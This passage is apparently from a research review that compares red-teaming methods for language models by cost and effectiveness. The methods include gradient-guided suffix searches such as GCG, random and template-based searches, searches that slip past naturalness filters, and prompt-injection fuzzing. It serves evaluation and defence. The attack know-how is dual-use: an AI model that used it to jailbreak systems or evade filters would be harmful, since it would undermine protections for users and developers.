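In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same small models and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Their alternative works on activations and approaches the rare event in stages. For example, six stages that each have a one-in-ten chance make a one-in-a-million event. Their method beat QLD on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other when the score penalized high and low estimates about equally. QLD did better under a score that penalizes low estimates more, because it tends to overestimate. A tester therefore has to decide which kind of error is worse before choosing a method.

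Angell and colleagues moved closer to realistic use by estimating the chance that a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed request. They sampled replies from a version of the model they had altered to comply more often, then reweighted them to match the original. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, but it requires white-box access and still depends on a judge.

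They also had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, and the change in wording could shift the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% for the riskiest paraphrase. An estimate for a single wording is a poor guide to how a model will respond when many people ask for the same thing. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model rather than the altered one, and devote more of the sampling to partial replies that seem to be heading towards a failure.

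*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the riskiest requests in a small test to forecast the worst results among up to 1,000 times as many requests. Such a forecast tends to be too low if real use includes a rare kind of request that the test lacks (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026).

### A checklist for reporting a comparison

- Define success, and say where the seeds came from and what access the tester had.
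- Check that complying with each seed would break the stated rule.
- Report the number of mutants, settings and replies per seed, including those that the search discarded, and explain how they combine into one rate.
- Give both methods the same number of tries, and send the unaltered seeds that many times too.
- Show the success rate at several numbers of tries, since the order may change.
- Use separate seeds for choosing the best mutants and for measuring how well they work.
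- Have people label random samples of both flagged and unflagged replies for every model and method. Report the judge's error rates for each, with the success rates before and after correction.
- Include the uncertainty from both the choice of seeds and the estimated judge errors.
- Specify an input distribution before making any claim about ordinary use.
- Keep every prompt, reply and verdict, so that others can recalculate the rates in a different way.

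## Which method finds the most failures for the same cost?

A tester may use queries, computing, training done before the test, or people's time to find a failure. Studies usually fix one of these and leave out the others, and the choice can change which method looks best.

### Four kinds of cost

Queries are the natural unit for a tester with black-box access, who pays for each one. They are a poor unit for comparing that tester with someone who runs the model on their own hardware, because queries differ in size. Counting arithmetic operations makes the comparison fairer. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents designed search algorithms, uses a common estimate:

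forward pass ≈ 2N(i + o)

backward pass ≈ 4N(i + o)

Here N is the number of weights, leaving out the embeddings, and i and o are the numbers of input and output tokens. A gradient requires both passes, so it costs as much as three forward passes. For a model with seven billion such weights, the estimate gives these figures:

| What the tester runs | Tokens | Operations each | Number for 10¹⁷ operations |
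|---|---|---|---|
| The loss of one short suffix and target | 25 | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 286,000 |
| The gradient for the same text | 25 | 1.05 × 10¹² | 95,000 |
| A 300-token reply to a 20-token prompt | 320 | 4.5 × 10¹² | 22,000 |

With texts this short, measuring a loss takes about a thirteenth as much computing as generating a reply, not counting the computing needed to judge the reply. A standard GCG search makes 256,000 loss evaluations, so it needs no more computing than generating about 20,000 replies in a black-box test.

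Training a prompt writer takes a fixed number of queries, so it saves queries overall only if the tester wants enough failures. Suppose random mutants of the puncture question cause one failure per 100 queries, while a trained prompt writer causes one per two queries but took 50,000 queries to train. The trained writer saves 98 queries per failure, so its total is lower only after about 510 failures.

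Human checking can outweigh everything else. If a method needs q queries per flag, each query costs c, each check costs h, and a share v of the flags are validated failures, then

cost per validated failure = (qc + h) / v

Suppose a query costs $0.01 and checking a flagged case costs $2. One method needs 100 queries per flag, and half its flags are valid, so each validated failure takes 200 queries and two checks, for a total of $6. Another method needs only five queries per flag, but a tenth of its flags are valid, so each validated failure takes 50 queries and ten checks, for a total of $20.50. The second method costs more than three times as much even though it uses a quarter of the queries. In the LEST study, where three people read every flagged case, each validated failure took about 49 readings.

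### Forcing random tokens

*Claudini* compared existing search methods on a task with no harmful content. Each method had to find a 15-token suffix that made a model produce ten randomly chosen tokens. Random tokens have no meaning for a method to exploit, so the result should depend on how well the method searches. Each run was limited to 10¹⁷ operations, and the study tested five models with roughly two to eight billion parameters.

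The score is the loss on targets that were not used to develop the methods. The paper defines this loss as a sum over the ten tokens, but the reported figures make sense only as averages per token. If so, GCG's average of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of 1.2% for each target token, and a loss of 13 to about two in a million.

The table groups the average losses by kind of search. BEAST appears under gradient-free search because it builds a suffix one token at a time without using gradients, although the paper lists it with the token-swapping methods.

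| Kind of search | Versions | Best loss | Median loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 22 | 3.23 | 5.48 | 15.97 |
| Relaxations | 6 | 4.44 | 11.11 | 17.77 |
| Gradient-free search | 5 | 10.51 | 13.01 | 15.73 |

Of the 22 gradient-guided token searches, 19 did better than the best gradient-free method. Of the six relaxations, which search over mixtures of tokens, PGD and ADC did about as well as GCG, and the other four did no better than gradient-free search.

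The ranking of methods also varied by model. ADC had the lowest loss of any existing method on Gemma-2-2B, at 0.27 compared with 1.78 for GCG. On Qwen-2.5-7B, ADC did worse than GCG, with a loss of 8.62 compared with 7.62.

This task suits gradients unusually well. Best-of-N normally looks for any of the many replies that a judge would flag. Here it had to produce one exact string, and the study used the loss in place of a judge. *Claudini* also removed other parts that researchers had designed for safety tests, and it warns that a low rank doesn't necessarily mean a method is weak.

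A method can also lower the loss without causing a failure. At the best average loss, 3.23, a ten-token target has a probability of about one in 100 trillion, so the benchmark mostly compares how close each method got to a target it did not reach.

### What tuning and AI agents added

*Claudini* then used Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, to tune 25 of the methods on Qwen-2.5-7B. Tuning lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, about the same as the best untuned methods, some up to three years newer. A new method that beats GCG at its default settings may therefore do so because its own settings are better.

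The gains from tuning did not always carry over to other models. Tuning cut ADC's loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on Llama-2-7B from 6.63 to 10.89. Tuning also takes a lot of compute. Optuna ran 100 trials per method, so if each trial used the full budget, tuning took at least 100 times as much compute as the run it was meant to improve.

Claude Opus 4.6, working as an agent, wrote and tested about 100 new variants. The best two had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best Optuna-tuned method. Most of the progress came from combining parts of existing methods and adjusting their settings. The agent's best loss on the training targets was 0.12 when it started with the whole collection and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone.

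These gains were uneven too. One of the two best variants scored 0.27 on Qwen, improving on the best tuned method's 2.24, but its 4.49 on Llama-2-7B was slightly worse than untuned GCG. This variant is a relaxation, so the weak median for relaxations reflects the versions people had built rather than a limit of the approach.

### When prompts must look natural

Random search did best in a different comparison. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested five methods under the same limit on how unnatural a prompt may be. Their filter uses counts of neighbouring token pairs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text, and rejects a prompt if any stretch of eight tokens is too improbable. They set the threshold so that 99.9% of natural text passes.

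The filter blocked nearly every prompt that the unmodified token searches produced. The team then changed each method so that it considered only prompts that would pass the filter. The table shows three of the five methods, with success rates averaged over ten open models.

| Method | No limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PRS (random token swaps inside a handwritten template) | 89% | 82% |
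| GCG (gradient-guided token swaps) | 28% | 24% |
| PAIR (rewriting by a language model) | 13% | 13% |

The limit lowered the token searches' scores by a few points but did not change the methods' ranking. It hardly affected PAIR, because PAIR writes natural prompts anyway, but PAIR still found fewer failures than GCG did under the same limit.

PRS did far better than GCG here but far worse in *Claudini*, where its average loss was 12.33. *Claudini* removed PRS's template and prepared starting suffixes, and made it match the whole target instead of the first token. The template probably explains much of the difference, and operation counts don't include the work of writing it.

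The way a tester measures naturalness also affects how much computation the search takes. On Llama-2-7B, PRS succeeded on 62% of 50 requests whether the naturalness limit used token pairs or the model's own perplexity. The median search took 5.2 × 10¹⁶ operations with token pairs and 2.3 × 10¹⁷ with perplexity, about 4.5 times as many. A tester who stopped between those two amounts could wrongly conclude that the perplexity limit made the model safer, which Boreiko and colleagues call a false sense of robustness.

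A limit like this can also reject ordinary users' requests. The token-pair filter rejected 0.3% of the team's requests in English but 68.7% of the same requests in Finnish.

### Gradient-guided against random suffixes

The most direct comparison of the two families uses suffixes of equal length. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, added ten tokens to the end of a text and tried to make a classifier change its label. They tested 100 texts per task. These are the success rates on classifiers with no special training:

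| Classifier and task | Random suffixes | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, film reviews | 98% | 99% |
| Pythia-1.4B, film reviews | 73% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B, spam | 55% | 96% |
| Pythia-1.4B, matching passwords | 92% | 92% |

The suffixes had equal length, but GCG had a larger search budget. The random method tried up to 500 suffixes, with one forward pass for each. GCG ran for ten rounds of 128 candidates and computed ten gradients, which adds up to about 1,310 forward passes, or 2.6 times as many. In three of the five rows, random suffixes came within four points of GCG with less than half the computing. The large gaps in the other two rows might shrink if both methods had the same budget.

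Random suffixes do well here partly because the classifier has only two labels, so a suffix just has to change one label to the other. A chatbot can reply in many ways, and few of them may count as the failure the tester is looking for.

Gradient guidance often mattered more after training had made a classifier more resistant to suffixes. After one kind of training against GCG, random suffixes succeeded on 8% of film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, while GCG still succeeded on 58%. A tester who used only random suffixes would have greatly overestimated how well the training had worked.

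Qwen-2.5-3B was an exception after training with the team's own method. It changed its label for 38% of the texts under random suffixes and 26% under GCG. With 100 texts, this gap could be due to chance, but He, Lin and colleagues suggest that random suffixes exploited a bias towards one label that GCG had not fully exposed. Either way, random suffixes take so little compute that testers can run them alongside a guided search.

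### Larger budgets and larger models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran random suffixes, GCG and BEAST with increasing amounts of compute, mainly on classifiers. Attack success rose smoothly with compute, and there was no level of compute at which a model became safe.

Larger models were not reliably harder to break. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model (7.6 million parameters) but less than 20% of the time against the 12-billion-parameter one. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to break than one with 124 million.

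This result also depends on how search effort is measured. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of search steps to reach a given success rate, so larger models were little better protected by that measure. Each step takes more operations on a larger model, so larger models always took more operations to break. Howe and colleagues also divide the compute used in the search by the compute used in the model's original training. By that measure, larger models were usually, but not always, harder to break.

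They also compared how useful each method's failures were for retraining models. Training on random suffixes cut GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped large models less. Training on GCG's suffixes protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker method. Failures that take little compute to find may therefore be less useful to a developer who wants to retrain a model on them.

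### Rewording, character edits or both

A tester who can only send prompts often chooses between rewording them and editing their characters. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) present PromptFuzz-SC, a search that can use either method or both, in *DeepSeek Robustness Against Semantic-Character Dual-Space Mutated Prompt Injection*. They ran it on DeepSeek with budgets of 25 to 200 queries, at two temperatures and two limits on reply length. The table gives the percentage of queries that succeeded, averaged over the budgets.

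| Temperature and longest reply | Rewording | Character edits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 256 tokens | 15.2 | 24.8 | 24.2 |
| 0.3, 512 tokens | 18.1 | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| 0.7, 256 tokens | 17.1 | 14.1 | 16.6 |
| 0.7, 512 tokens | 16.7 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Average | 16.8 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

Ren, Pan and colleagues conclude that the combination is the strongest strategy overall. It has the highest average but led in only one of the four settings. It beats character edits by one percentage point, or two successes in 200 queries, and the paper gives no margin of error.

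The three methods rank in opposite orders depending on how queries are counted. Dividing all queries by all successes gives 5.3 queries per success for the combination, 5.6 for character edits and 6.0 for rewording. The paper also reports the average number of queries needed for a first success, which was 36.5 for the combination, 34.8 for character edits and 34.1 for rewording.

The success rates are uncertain because rules decided which replies counted as successes. A reply had to contain no refusal, have at least 40 characters and look substantive. As with LEST's judges, a helpful answer to a mutant that had become harmless could pass. Some of the rewording operators also added invented context, so they changed more than the wording. The three strategies seem to perform about equally, and this evidence gives a tester with 200 queries little reason to prefer one.

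### Guided search on working applications

Feedback more clearly helps black-box testers with larger budgets. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots for unsafe replies and two in-car assistants, one of them an industrial system from BMW, for wrong recommendations. If a driver asks for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4 and the assistant suggests a Chinese one, the test has found a failure.

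STELLAR describes each request by features such as the type of venue, the cuisine, the politeness of the wording and the number of misspellings. A language model turns the features into a sentence. A genetic search then recombines the features of the requests that scored best, so testers can mix rewording and typing errors without choosing between them in advance. The navigation tests had 13 features and about 11.7 million combinations.

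The team fixed the search time at two hours for safety and three for navigation, enough for about 1,000 tests. STELLAR found on average 2.5 times, and up to 4.3 times, as many failures as the existing methods. Limiting search time rather than queries to the tested model has the advantage of including the work of writing each request and judging each reply.

The same team's follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), reports more than a million tests across 18 combinations of application and model. Guided search found substantially more failures than random or combinatorial testing in nearly all of them. A version of guided search that also rewarded distance from earlier failures found fewer failures but more types of failure on all five systems. The prompt-injection systems AutoPI and CtH showed a similar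 trade-off. The better method therefore depends on whether the tester wants more failures or a wider variety of them.

### Matching the method to the job

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that most of the published robustness claims they examined did not hold under tests adapted to the defence. They judged gradient methods for language models still unreliable and generally recommended methods that work directly on text. The tuned and agent-designed algorithms in the later paper *Claudini* search much better on its benchmark, so that judgement may already be out of date for testers with white-box access.

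The table shows the access, budget and purpose each approach suits. "No evidence" marks cells where these studies did not compare the approaches at equal cost. None of the studies measured how much human checking each approach needs per validated failure, so the table leaves that out.

| Approach | Access | Up to about 500 queries | Larger budgets | Purpose it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic substitution | Black-box | About level with character edits on DeepSeek | No evidence | Checking that a model responds consistently to different wordings |
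| Random perturbation | Black-box for text, white-box for embeddings | About level with rewording on DeepSeek; often enough to fool an untrained classifier | Well behind gradients on exact targets; ahead of GCG when PRS added a handwritten template | A cheap first test and a baseline for other methods |
| Gradient-guided search | White-box | No evidence; one standard GCG step already takes 512 evaluations | Usually best for exact targets, but the best version varies by model | Stress-testing an open model or a hardened classifier |
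| Guided search without gradients | Black-box | No clear gain from combining operators on DeepSeek | About 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods in STELLAR | Finding many failures in an application, or more types with a reward for variety |
| Trained prompt writer | Black-box, plus computing for training | No evidence; training alone usually exceeds this budget | CtH led other prompt-injection systems; no evidence against the three main families | Testing similar systems repeatedly, which spreads the cost of training |
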